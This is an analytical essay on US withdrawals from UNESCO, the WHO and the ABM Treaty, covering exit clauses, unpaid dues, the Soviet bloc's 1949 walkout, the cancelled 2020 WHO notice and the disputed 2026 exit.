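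Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, said the American reasons were the same as seven years earlier even though the situation had "changed profoundly", according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). The complaint about Israel was the same, but the other reasons had changed. In 2017 the State Department also cited the need for reform and the arrears, which UNESCO and Congress could in principle have dealt with. In 2025 it objected to UNESCO's goals, which most other members support, and that leaves much less to negotiate during the notice period.

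As of early December 2026, the US withdrawal is due to take effect on 31 December 2026 under UNESCO's exit clause. In January 2026, almost a year early, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed UNESCO among the agencies to which the United States does not belong.

UNESCO has meanwhile continued to seek a larger role in the debate over AI. Azoulay's successor, Khaled el-Enany, said in September 2026 that the agency was "uniquely positioned" to moderate the worldwide discussion of AI's risks, according to Arab News' *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate* (2026). If the exit goes ahead, the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, will not be a member of UNESCO.

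### The money since 2023

It is hard to establish how much the United States has paid since it rejoined. The $150 million was only a request to Congress, and the roughly $75 million for 2025 reported in Smithsonian magazine's *The U.S. Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time* was only what the agency expected to receive from the United States. That amount is about one year's dues and would leave nothing for the old debt. After the notice, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the United States "hasn't paid arrears for a long time", but he was not a neutral source.

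The United States gave notice ten weeks before the waiver expired on 30 September 2025, but it remains a member, and liable for dues, until the end of 2026. Unless Congress extended the waiver, the laws of 1990 and 1994 bar payment again for the final fifteen months of membership. In that case the United States would leave as it did in 2018, owing dues that its own law did not allow it to pay.

UNESCO depends less on American funding than it did in 2011. The United States then paid 22 percent of the regular budget, and together with Japan, Germany and France it paid more than half. In July 2025 Azoulay put the American contribution at 8 percent of the total budget and said that voluntary contributions had doubled since 2018, which she credited to a large number of member states and private contributors (*关于美国退出联合国教科文组织的声明*, UNESCO's bilingual copy of her statement).

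The US share of UNESCO's income fell because the rest of that income grew, while US dues stayed about the same. The United States was again assessed at 22 percent of the regular budget when it returned in 2023, according to India Education Diary's *United States of America return to UNESCO*. Its dues of about $75 million were close to what it had paid before 2011. If $75 million is 8 percent of the total, the total is about $940 million a year. Cottiero and Haggard give a budget of about $1.4 billion without stating the period. Dues of $75 million a year would be 5 percent of that budget if it covers one year and 11 percent if it covers two, so 8 percent is plausible as a rough figure.

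Voluntary contributions are also a weaker substitute for regular budget funding than they appear, because a donor can pay for a programme and still leave the agency without enough staff to run it. The Congressional Research Service described an example from Afghanistan after the 2011 cut. Japan's voluntary contributions paid for a programme that taught soldiers to read, but the UNESCO field office that helped run it depended on the regular budget.

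Azoulay said in July 2025 that UNESCO was not considering layoffs "at this stage". The agency would continue its core activities with fewer resources, according to Finestre sull'Arte's *Washington announces withdrawal from UNESCO, Azoulay*. But she acknowledged that the loss would affect its work in the coming years or force it to look for other funds, as The Brussels Times' *UNESCO had expected US withdrawal, but still regrets it* reported. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* records that at the Board's 222nd session, later that year, members expected her successor to lead the reform of the agency and present a clear spending plan. Some were already asking for stronger field offices in Africa and the Pacific, which would cost more.

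## The WHO's missing exit clause and the cancelled notice of 2020

### Why the constitution has no exit clause

Unlike UNESCO, the WHO never added an exit clause to its constitution, even though Poland and Czechoslovakia walked out of both organisations.

Governments agreed on that constitution at a conference in New York in the summer of 1946. The official record, WHO's *Summary Report on Proceedings, Minutes and Final Acts*, mentions the missing exit clause only in passing, in describing a dispute over amendments. The United States wanted ordinary amendments to take effect once approved by two-thirds of the World Health Assembly, where every member has one vote. India wanted each amendment to bind only the members that ratified it. Under the compromise, an amendment binds every member once the Assembly has adopted it by a two-thirds vote and two-thirds of the members have accepted it. A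 state could therefore end up with obligations it had voted against. To satisfy India, the conference put a statement in its proceedings that a member "is not bound to remain in the Organization" if an amendment changes its rights and obligations in a way it has not agreed to and cannot accept.

This statement is not part of the constitution, but it is good evidence of what the drafters thought about withdrawal. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Can the US Leave the WHO?* (2026), the lawyer Giulia Bosi infers that they considered withdrawal and meant to allow it only in this one case. The WHO takes the same view. *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026) quotes a report in which the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, writes that the drafters wanted a completely universal organisation because the struggle against disease is worldwide, and so "deliberately omitted any withdrawal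 clause". The WHO has an obvious interest in this reading, but it is probably right, because the conference had thought about withdrawal enough to write an exception for one kind.

Fletcher also calls the exception purely theoretical, in the mistaken belief that the WHO has never changed its constitution. The members have amended it, for example to enlarge the Executive Board from 18 seats to 34, but none of the departures described below was based on an amendment.

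### The condition Congress attached

The missing clause worried Congress when it considered membership. The first Senate draft would have let the United States leave on 90 days' notice. The final joint resolution, approved on 14 June 1948, reserved a right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year" (U.S. Congress, 1948). It also recorded Congress's understanding that nothing in the WHO constitution committed the United States to pass any particular health legislation.

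President Truman signed the instrument of acceptance the same day, according to the White House's *Statement by the President Upon Signing Resolution Providing for U.S. Membership*. He made the acceptance "subject to" the resolution, and the United States deposited the instrument with the UN a week later.

A resolution of Congress cannot by itself change what a country owes other states under a treaty. The American right to leave rests on the first World Health Assembly's decision to recognise the US acceptance as valid, condition included. The vote was unanimous, according to Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026). The text of the WHO constitution did not change, so no other member can use the exception. Gian Luca Burci, a former Legal Counsel of the WHO whom Bosi quotes, calls the United States "the sole WHO member state with an undisputable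 right of withdrawal".

The other members also accepted the proviso about money, which is badly drafted. It doesn't say whether the "current" fiscal year is the one in which the United States gives notice or the one in which it leaves. An article in Just Security suggests that the 90-day notice period in the first draft may explain the ambiguity. The WHO's fiscal year follows the calendar, so 90 days' notice given before October would have expired in the same fiscal year, and the question would seldom have come up. Once the notice period was a full year, the two dates always fell in different years.

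The proviso also doesn't make clear what happens if the United States doesn't pay. Payment could be a condition of leaving, so that the country remains a member until it settles its dues, or it could be a debt, so that the exit takes effect on schedule and the WHO is left with a claim. Just Security argues for the first reading and cites the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who told a hearing in July 1947 that the United States would pay for the year in which it withdrew "so that we do not abruptly upset their financial arrangements". His remark explains the purpose of the payment but fits either reading. The words "provided, however" are stronger evidence that payment is a condition.

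### The Soviet bloc leaves and comes back

The WHO had existed for less than a year when members began to leave. On 16 February 1949 the Soviet Union informed the Director-General, Brock Chisholm, that it no longer considered itself a member. Ukraine and Byelorussia, Soviet republics with their own seats, did the same. They complained that the WHO was doing unsatisfactory work against disease and cost its members too much.

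Chisholm refused to accept the resignations. He replied that the constitution had no provision for withdrawal, and that it was too early to judge an organisation after four months' work in 1948 and a few weeks in 1949, according to *Soviet Walks Out of the World Health Organisation of the United Nations* (1949). He also telegraphed the other members to ask for help in changing the three governments' minds. *Soviet Leaves U.N. Agency* (1949) put the three republics' dues for that year at £87,500 of a £1 million budget. They had not paid these dues, and the Soviet Union had never paid anything, so the WHO lost little actual income when they left.

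Accounts of how many states withdrew range from seven to ten. Fletcher lists seven: the three Soviet republics, Bulgaria, Romania, Albania and Czechoslovakia. But a summary in the journal *International Organization*, *World Health Organization* (1950), describes Poland, which isn't on that list, as the tenth member to withdraw. Part of the difference is timing, since Poland's notice arrived on 15 August 1950, almost three months after the end of the Assembly that dealt with the earlier departures. The remaining two were probably Hungary and the Chinese Nationalist government. Ten is therefore the better count of members that declared an exit in those two years, and nine of them belonged to the Soviet bloc.

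The Assembly of May 1950 declined to accept the resignations, again because the constitution did not provide for them, and asked the governments to reconsider. The WHO came to call these states "inactive members". They stayed away and paid nothing, but the WHO still counted them as members and kept assessing their dues. Others disagreed. Verdragenbank's *Constitution of the World Health Organisation*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists Albania's membership as ending on 25 February 1950.

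In July 1955 a Soviet delegate, Pavel Kumykin, told a UN meeting that his country would resume its activity in the WHO, the N.Z. Press Association's *World Health Organisation* reported. This raised the question of the unpaid dues, which the Assembly settled in May 1956. Returning members would pay their full assessment for the years in which they had taken part and 5 percent of it for the other years, according to *World Health Organization* (1956) in *International Organization*.

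Under the 1956 terms, a state with dues of $100,000 a year that took part for one year and then stayed away for seven would owe $135,000 instead of $800,000. It would not have to rejoin, because the WHO considered that it had never left. Fletcher writes that all the absent states had returned by 1956, but the United Nations yearbook for 1957 shows that some took longer. The Soviet Union, Albania, Bulgaria and Poland returned to the Assembly that year, and Romania was only then resuming participation.

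These terms were much softer than UNESCO's, since the members that returned to UNESCO in the 1950s eventually paid all their dues. They also rewarded absence, because a state that stayed away saved 95 percent of its dues and lost nothing permanently. But the WHO had no means of collecting the debts, so in 1956 it could only accept a token payment and have the Soviet bloc back, or keep a large unpaid claim. Refusing the resignations made it simple for the states to return, although it had not kept any of them participating during those seven or eight years.

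Argentina has since tested whether this practice still holds. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* (2026) reports that it gave notice of withdrawal on 17 March 2025, relying on the Vienna Convention's rules for treaties without exit clauses. The UN's Legal Counsel pointed out that the WHO constitution has no exit clause and left the matter to the Assembly, according to WHO's *Colaboración dentro del sistema de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). Tedros advised the members not to treat the notice as effective. But a year later, Argentina's foreign minister announced that the exit was complete.

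At the Assembly of May 2026, Paraguay proposed recognising Argentina's departure, while a group led by Norway wanted to avoid doing so. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) describes a day of bargaining that ended in a compromise. The members took note of Argentina's letter, said they would always welcome its cooperation, and decided that "no further action at this stage is desirable" (WHO, *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*). Burci expected the UN to keep listing Argentina as a member. The members were divided on whether a right to leave exists, and by taking no further action they avoided both creating such a right and starting a dispute with a government that had already stopped taking part.

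### The notice of July 2020

President Trump cut off American funding to the WHO in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, saying it was "virtually controlled by China" (Daily Excelsior's *Biden orders US to rejoin WHO, UN chief welcomes re-engagement*). In May he announced that the United States would leave because the agency had "failed to make the requested and greatly needed reforms", HSToday reported. The legal effect was unclear at first. In Devex's *How could the US withdraw from WHO?*, Burci said that a statement in the Rose Garden was not enough to judge by, and that Trump might only intend to keep the money frozen and disengage.

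The United States gave formal notice in a letter of 6 July 2020 to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, the depositary of the WHO constitution. The letter set the exit date as 6 July 2021, giving the one year's notice that the 1948 resolution required.

By then the halt in funding had made a lawful exit harder. Just Security's *The US Cannot Withdraw from the WHO Without First Paying Its Dues* argued in 2020 that the freeze would obstruct the withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, a legal note from June 2020, likewise interpreted the resolution as requiring the United States to pay its dues before an exit could take effect. How much it owed depended on whether the "current fiscal year" meant 2020, when it gave notice, or 2021, when it would leave.

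Nobody had to resolve these questions, because Joe Biden won the election in November and retracted the July letter on 20 January 2021, his first day in office. He wrote to Guterres that the United States "intends to remain a member" (White House's *Letter to His Excellency António Guterres* (2021)), and sent a similar letter to Tedros. The next day, the UN notified the other parties under the heading "withdrawal of notification of withdrawal" (United Nations' *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (2021)). The retraction came 198 days into the notice period, with 167 left.

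Neither the WHO constitution nor the 1948 resolution mentions retracting a notice of withdrawal. But the general law of treaties allows a state to revoke one before it takes effect, and nobody blocked the US from doing so. UN News (2021) reported that Guterres welcomed the American decision, and Devex's *On his first day in office, Biden retracts US withdrawal from WHO* reported that the WHO's leadership did too.

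The United States never left the WHO, although Daily Excelsior and others wrote that it had "rejoined", so Biden did not have to accept the constitution again. Doing so would have been easy, since the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) lets any UN member join by signing or accepting it. But a new acceptance would have raised the question of whether the special right to leave still applied, and the Assembly might have had to approve that right a second time. Retracting the notice required no vote in Geneva and no special terms for old debts, such as those UNESCO's members had to approve in 2023. It also left the 1948 right intact for the next president who wanted to use it.

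This outcome depended on the length of the notice period. If Congress had kept the 90-day period in its first draft, a notice given on 6 July 2020 would have expired on 4 October, a month before the election. With a one-year period, any notice that a president gives after 20 January of an election year is still pending when the next term begins, and a successor can cancel it with a letter. A one-year period does not give the same protection against a notice given early in a term. Trump's second notice, given in January 2025, expired with three years of his presidency left.

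### What the cancelled exit cost

Cancelling the notice didn't undo the nine months without normal funding. A later government could settle the unpaid dues, but most American support for the WHO has historically been voluntary, so the WHO could never claim most of the money at stake in 2020. The halt was not total, since the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* describes a one-time payment of up to $108 million. It also notes that administrations have some flexibility in how much they give the agency, which helps explain how Trump could stop the money in April, before the legal process of withdrawal began.

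The United States had also started to withdraw the government staff it had lent to the WHO. Anthony Fauci, Biden's chief medical adviser, told the agency on 21 January 2021 that this would stop, according to a transcript by Rev (2021), and Courthouse News reported that American contributions would resume. The year's notice had given the WHO little time to prepare, because the United States began withdrawing money and staff at once, during the COVID-19 pandemic and while it was still a full member.

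The damage to trust is harder to measure. After January 2021 the WHO had its largest traditional donor back, but it knew that a president could give notice again at any time without new legislation. The retraction did not settle the quarrel over China, the handling of the pandemic and the American share of the costs. Trump raised the same complaints when he announced a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, exactly four years after Biden's letter.

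## The WHO exit of 2026 and the unpaid dues

### The second notice

President Trump signed Executive Order 14155, which began the second withdrawal, within hours of taking office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025), directed officials to move "with all practicable speed" to pause money for the WHO, recall American staff and find other partners for the WHO's work. It also ended American participation in negotiations on a Pandemic Agreement and on amendments to the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks.

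In the order, Trump complained that the WHO demanded far more from the United States than from China, and that China contributed nearly 90 percent less despite having three times as many people. The 90 percent figure is wrong for assessed contributions, or dues. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) lists China's for 2025 at $87.6 million, about a third less than the American $130.3 million. The figure is roughly right if it includes voluntary contributions. HHS, the US health department, puts average American payments in recent years at $111 million in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions. The United States could have cut the voluntary contributions at any time without leaving the WHO.

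The order also revoked Biden's letter of January 2021, which had retracted the first notice. If the revocation had revived that notice, given in July 2020, the United States could have argued that the one-year notice period had ended long ago. Instead the administration gave a new notice on 22 January 2025. The UN told the other parties the next day that the withdrawal "would take effect" on 22 January 2026 under the congressional resolution of 1948 (United Nations' *United States of America* (2025)). The dispute now centres on that resolution's proviso about American dues.

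The news site Health Policy Watch reported that by early February Washington had frozen its contributions, which made up about 18 percent of the WHO's budget. American officials still registered for the Executive Board's meeting that month, but afterwards they stopped attending WHO meetings in an official capacity.

By the end of March 2025, according to the WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025), the United States had ended several agreements on voluntary contributions. This took away $259 million that the WHO had not yet spent, including $100 million for emergencies and $32.6 million for eradicating polio. The WHO also thought the United States was unlikely to pay its dues, so it cut the assessed contributions it expected for 2024–25 from $1,148 million to $887 million. Together, these changes reduced the money the WHO was counting on by about $520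 million, ten weeks into the one-year notice period.

The WHO's core programmes were still 96 percent funded, counting money it expected to raise. But donors had earmarked much of that money for particular projects, and the WHO relies on dues and other flexible funds to pay its staff. It forecast a $317 million gap in salary funding for 2025, half of it at headquarters. It expected to save $148 million by restricting travel, freezing some purchases, renegotiating contracts and not replacing retirees, and it warned that it would also have to shrink its workforce.

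### Has the United States left?

The US government declared its withdrawal from the WHO complete on 22 January 2026, in a statement published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). HHS added that the United States "has completed the legal withdrawal process". Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the United States would have further contact with the WHO only to carry out the withdrawal and protect Americans' health.

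The United States had paid none of its dues for 2024 or 2025. According to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, the State Department said it would make no payments before the withdrawal because the WHO's failures during the pandemic had already cost Americans too much. That reason doesn't address the 1948 condition, but on the day of the exit the government said that the arrangement does not require the United States to pay its dues, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026).

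The government has an arguable case if it meant only that it may leave first and pay later, but a much weaker one if it meant that it never has to pay, because the United States owes the money on either reading of the 1948 proviso.

The health-law scholar Lawrence Gostin told NPR that leaving without paying was "unlawful". He said nothing was stopping the president, because nobody had sued and Congress was not acting. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a sovereign country is entitled to leave, and called the WHO's attitude "somewhat juvenile".

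The WHO's formal position is more cautious than some news reports suggest. In a January 2026 report to the Executive Board, Director-General Tedros asked the members to consider which year is the "current fiscal year" and whether payment is a condition of the right to withdraw, but he did not answer either question. Steven Solomon, the WHO's legal officer, also called the American exit an "open question" for the members, according to *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* (Cullinan, 2026).

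Still, the secretariat fairly clearly thinks the United States must pay its dues to withdraw. Its February 2025 paper on dues already referred to the United States meeting its financial obligations "as a condition of withdrawal". In April 2026 Tedros told reporters that withdrawal required a year's notice and payment of the arrears, and that the United States had given notice but not paid. He saw "no signals" that it would pay (Dawn's *Departing US still owes money, says WHO chief* (2026)).

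The WHO's public statements follow this view. In its statement of 24 January, WHO (2026) regretted the American "notification of withdrawal" and hoped that the United States would "return to active participation". Its website has carried a notice that the notification is "pending consideration" by the governing bodies. The WHO at first refused to return the American flag that had flown outside its headquarters, because it did not consider the withdrawal final. Rubio and Kennedy complained about this in their joint statement. Later that month, the US mission in Geneva said that the flag was on its way back to the United States.

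### How much the United States owes

Published figures for the US debt to the WHO range from $133 million to about $280 million, although nearly all cover the same two years. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* gives the highest figure.

**Published figures for unpaid US dues to the WHO**

| Source | Date | Sum | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|
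| WHO | May 2025 | $261 million removed from expected income | 2024 and 2025 |
| Just Security | January 2026 | At least $133 million | Over $3 million for 2023, and $65 million each for 2024 and 2025 |
| Fletcher | January 2026 | $260.6 million | $130.3 million each for 2024 and 2025 |
| CIDRAP | January 2026 | $278 million | 2024 and 2025 |
| Health Policy Watch | May 2026 | About $280 million | 2024 and 2025 |

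Currency probably explains most of the differences. The WHO bills its larger members half in US dollars and half in Swiss francs. Just Security's figure of $65 million a year is half of the $130.3 million annual dues, so it seems to include only the dollar half. The higher figures probably reflect the exchange rate. The franc gained roughly 13 percent against the dollar in 2025, and a rise of that size in the dollar value of the franc half would turn a debt of $260.6 million into $278 million. The debt is therefore best described as two years' dues, assessed at $260.6 million and worth about $280 million by May 2026.

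Half of the debt dates from before the notice. The Biden administration had not paid the 2024 dues when it left office, which was normal because the United States usually pays UN agencies late.

If the United States is still a member, its debt is also still growing. In the WHO's draft figures, total assessments for 2026 are about $689 million, and the American share is 22 percent, or about $152 million. That would bring the arrears to more than $410 million by the end of 2026.

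How much the United States would have to pay to leave lawfully depends on what "current fiscal year" means. If it means the year of the notice, and only that year's dues count, the United States would owe $130.3 million for 2025. If older arrears count too, it would owe about twice that. If it means the year of the exit, the United States would also owe dues for 2026, when by its own account it was a member for only three weeks. Just Security argues that the United States must pay at least everything due through 2025, but notes that nobody needs to determine the exact amount while Washington is paying nothing.

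### What the members decided

The Executive Board was supposed to advise the World Health Assembly on both withdrawals when it met in February 2026. But only one of its 34 members, Israel, spoke about the American one, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). Israel's ambassador said the exit had taken effect and there was "no valid reason to further discuss this matter". The Board took no position.

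The other members had good reasons to keep quiet. Calling the exit valid would have weakened the WHO's claim to more than $250 million, and calling it invalid would have started a quarrel with Washington. China, which was not on the Board, said it was astonished by the silence. Its representative argued that "members cannot enter or exit at their will" and asked for clearer rules on changes of membership (Fletcher 2026, *Argentina*).

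On 21 May the Assembly's Committee B agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the dues for 2024–25 remain unpaid. The full Assembly normally approves the committee's decisions without further debate. The WHO can suspend a member's vote once its arrears reach the total of its dues for the previous two full years. The committee applied this rule to the United States and nine developing countries, including Nigeria and Panama, in the same resolution. Iran and Grenada had also been on the list but came off it that day because they had paid enough.

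The committee took the decision by consensus, and nobody mentioned the American withdrawal. Burci, the WHO's former Legal Counsel, nonetheless called the decision "consequential", because it meant that for the WHO the United States was "still a member until it pays". He is probably right, since a country that has left has no vote to suspend. But this is an inference from a routine decision about arrears. The members did not declare the withdrawal invalid or answer either of Tedros's questions.

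The suspension will have little immediate effect on a government that has stopped attending. It could matter more in May 2027, when members are due to elect Tedros's successor. The seven candidates include Song Li, a public health official nominated by China, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026). If the United States changed its mind in time to oppose the Chinese candidate, it would have to deal with its arrears before it could vote.

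The Assembly took up Argentina's withdrawal the next day. In February the Board had forwarded a draft by Argentina and Israel that recommended accepting the withdrawal, although Australia and Switzerland wanted more legal analysis first. The Assembly instead noted Argentina's letter and took no further action. According to BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026), an AFP report, the resolution used exactly the same language members used in 1950, when the Soviet bloc walked out.

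Argentina's dues were only about $4.1 million a year, so the argument was mostly about principle. Bolivia and Chile said they respected Argentina's sovereign decision, while the African group regretted any loss of universality. Sigrid Kranawetter, the WHO's director for governing bodies, objected to the word "withdrawal", which she called "legally not correct". She said a government could stop taking part whenever it liked but would still be a member.

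Practical cooperation has continued despite the dispute. The WHO worked closely with Argentina on a hantavirus outbreak in 2026, and Argentina's ambassador promised that his country would keep following international health rules. Argentina and the United States also remain in the Pan American Health Organization, which is older than the WHO and serves as its regional office for the Americas. As of February 2026, the United States owed that organisation $136.5 million, including its dues for 2026.

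### Why the ambiguity suits both sides

The Trump administration can tell voters that the United States has left, and nobody can make it pay its dues. The WHO keeps its claim to the money and avoids accepting a withdrawal whose terms it believes the United States has not met. An article in Think Global Health describes this as a bet that a later American government will want to come back, as the Soviet bloc did in the 1950s.

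Such a government could resume the US seat by saying that the country had only been inactive. It would not have to accept the WHO's constitution again, which according to the article would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. That may overstate the difficulty, because Congress approved membership in 1948 by joint resolution, which needs only simple majorities. But a president would probably still prefer to avoid any vote in Congress.

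The United States might also get most of its later dues forgiven, as the Soviet bloc did in 1956. If a new president resumed participation in January 2029, and American dues stayed at $152 million a year from 2026 to 2028, the United States would owe about $715 million in full dues for 2024 to 2028. On the Soviet bloc's terms, it would owe full dues for 2024 and 2025 but only 5 percent of its dues for 2026 to 2028, for a total of about $283 million.

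The United Nations made a similar concession to Indonesia, which stopped participating in 1965 and later paid 10 percent of its dues for the period of its absence. Secretary-General U Thant explained that Indonesia had received no benefits from membership during that time. The same reasoning would help the United States, but it would find it hard to ask for a discount on 2024 because it attended WHO meetings throughout that year.

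Ambiguity also has drawbacks. It rewards members for not paying, as the 1956 terms did, and it leaves the United States with its special right to withdraw. Two articles in Think Global Health disagree about how it will affect other members. The article on the American exit expects the WHO's refusal to accept withdrawals to discourage imitators, while the one on Argentina warns that leaving the legal questions open may encourage them. In February Israel's representative said there were "strong public voices" at home for leaving too.

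### A smaller budget and higher dues

In February 2025 the WHO's secretariat proposed a "78% model". Under this model, the WHO would calculate every member's dues as usual, then leave out the American 22 percent when setting the budget, without charging it to other members. In May 2025 the members approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27.

This was 21 percent less than the $5.3 billion originally planned, although the WHO gives the cut as 22 percent, probably because it worked from unrounded figures. The new budget was about 15 percent below the previous two-year base budget of $4.97 billion. By January 2026 the WHO had raised three-quarters of the smaller budget and was still $1.05 billion short.

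The WHO halved its senior management and, as Cullinan reported in January 2026, cut about 22 percent of its posts. Fletcher reported a planned reduction of about 25 percent in the regular workforce by June, and Health Policy Watch gave nearly the same figure in May. Together, these estimates clearly show that the WHO has lost between a fifth and a quarter of its staff posts.

The American exit was the main cause of these cuts but not the only one. The United States gave the WHO $1.284 billion in 2022–23, more than any other donor. Other governments have also reduced their support. According to People's Health Movement (2026), a network of health activists, Germany cut its contribution by half, and Tedros appealed to it at the 2026 Assembly to restore the funding.

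The WHO had begun to reduce its dependence on voluntary contributions before Trump returned to office. These made up 20 percent of its budget in 1950 and 80 percent by 2017. In 2022 the members agreed to raise assessed contributions in steps, from 16 percent of the core budget in 2020–21 to 50 percent by 2030–31. They approved a 20 percent increase for 2024–25 and another for 2026–27. According to APA News, Tedros said in May 2026 that the funding cuts would have been catastrophic without these two increases.

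The second increase replaces a good part of the missing American dues. According to the WHO's draft figures, members other than the United States were due to pay about $448 million in 2025 and $537 million in 2026. The increase is about $90 million a year, compared with the roughly $130 million a year that the United States was supposed to pay. But it does not replace American voluntary contributions, which were several times larger than the dues.

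China's dues rose much more than the average, from $87.6 million in 2025 to $137.8 million in 2026. Its share of the total rose from 15 to 20 percent under the new UN scale, on top of the general increase in dues. China was one of only two countries to oppose the general increase at the Board's meeting in February 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*.

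The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) calls China the WHO's largest assessed contributor, but notes that its voluntary donations remained low in 2025. That ranking is correct if the United States has left, but if the WHO's view of the law is right, the United States still has the largest assessment and isn't paying it. Either way, China now pays more in dues than the United States was assessed in 2025, but it has not come close to replacing the American money.

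Tedros has presented the higher dues as a way to avoid this problem in future. He told the Board in February 2026 that he wanted "non-dependence on a handful of donors" and a WHO that was no longer a contractor to the biggest of them (Dawn's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*). Members must still approve the remaining increases, and in May he urged them to keep their promise.

### The United States outside the WHO

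The administration has replaced some of its work with the WHO by making agreements with individual countries. Fletcher reported that by late January 2026 the administration had signed about 15, mostly in Africa and worth an estimated $16 billion. The agreements also followed the closure of USAID, the American aid agency, and probably replace much of its work. This makes it misleading to compare their value with what the United States used to give the WHO, which was less than a twentieth as much in an average year.

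Bilateral agreements are less suited to detecting new diseases, which can start anywhere. Gostin told Fortune (2026) that the United States was unlikely to sign agreements with more than a couple of dozen countries. He doubted that China, where many new viruses first appear, would be one of them. Doctors Without Borders objected that American officials were openly making health aid depend on access to minerals.

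It is less clear how far the United States has cut itself off from the WHO's technical work. The Infectious Diseases Society of America warned that the country would no longer take part in the global influenza monitoring system, which supplies the data and virus samples used to update the vaccine each year. But American government scientists joined the WHO's consultation on the vaccine in 2025, after the United States had given notice of withdrawal. A senior health official told reporters in January 2026 that such limited contact might continue.

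The United States has given up more influence over new rules. The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025 after American negotiators stopped taking part, and in early 2026 they were negotiating an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines developed from them. The United States can refuse to join the agreement, but it has no say in what the annex requires of other countries.

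The United States can still vote on health questions in the General Assembly because it is a member of the United Nations. Governments had hoped to adopt a declaration on preparing for pandemics by consensus on 25 September 2026, but objections forced a vote. The declaration passed on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against it.

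## The ABM Treaty withdrawal of 2002

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in a dispute over whether being able to shoot down incoming missiles makes a country safer. Money was not a factor, because the treaty had two parties, no secretariat and no dues.

### What the treaty limited

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it took effect that October. Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred each country from deploying a missile defence for its whole territory or providing "a base for such a defense". Article III allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental missiles. Each site could have up to 100 interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming warheads. In 1974 the two governments agreed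 to keep only one site each. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The Grand Forks system has been inactive since 1976, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks.

Under Article V, neither country could develop, test or deploy missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each country had to place new early-warning radars at the edge of its territory, facing outward. Large radars take years to build, so restricting them probably lengthened the breakout time, which is how long a state needs to gain a decisive advantage by dropping a limit.

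Defences against shorter-range missiles stayed legal. Each country used its own satellites and other sensors to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's sensors. The only joint body was the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could discuss suspected violations, changes in the strategic situation and possible amendments.

### Why defences invite more missiles

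According to the treaty's preamble, limiting missile defences would help to curb "the race in strategic offensive arms". For example, suppose country A has 1,000 warheads and expects 300 to survive a surprise attack by country B. A believes it can deter B if 200 would get through in retaliation. B then builds 400 interceptors. A cannot know how well they work, so it plans for the worst case, in which each one stops a warhead and none of the 300 arrives. To be sure of landing 200, A needs 600 surviving warheads, which requires an arsenal of 2,000 at the same survival rate. If the interceptors actually miss half the time, about 1,330 would have been enough. But B now faces 2,000 warheads and has a reason to build more interceptors.

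If B has only 100 interceptors, the limit after 1974, 200 of A's original 300 survivors would still land, and A has no reason to build anything. The attacker can also add warheads fairly easily, because one missile can carry several. Lamb and Grego (2026) write in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that a single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. That would be enough to occupy every interceptor the treaty allowed.

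This logic required both governments to deliberately leave their own people exposed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, objects that the policy gave the adversary a "free ride" to strike the United States. Robert Joseph, who handled the withdrawal on President George W. Bush's National Security Council staff, said in a 2012 talk that the Soviet Union began its most ambitious nuclear expansion after signing the treaty (reprinted in Haislmaier and Holmes's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, 2013). This is a fair objection to anyone who expected the treaty to end the arms race by itself, but it doesn't refute the argument in the example, which is only that large defences would have given both sides a further reason to build.

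### The exit clause

Article XV begins by giving the treaty "unlimited duration", so it would continue until a party acted to end it. The two countries signed a companion agreement on offensive missiles the same day, which the State Department (1972) described as "limited in scope and time".

Article XV(2) contains the supreme-interests clause. In this version, the extraordinary events must be "related to the subject matter" of the treaty. The departing party must give six months' notice, half the default period in the Vienna Convention, and the notice must state the events.

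This sets strict conditions for withdrawal. The events must be extraordinary, must concern missile defence or something close to it, and must already have endangered the country's highest interests. But the party that wants to leave decides whether these conditions are met, "in exercising its national sovereignty". It also has to send its statement only to the other party. In the 2001 exchange with Kirgis and other lawyers, David Sloss contrasted this with the wider notice that the NPT requires, and inferred that the ABM Treaty's drafters regarded withdrawal as a matter for the two countries alone.

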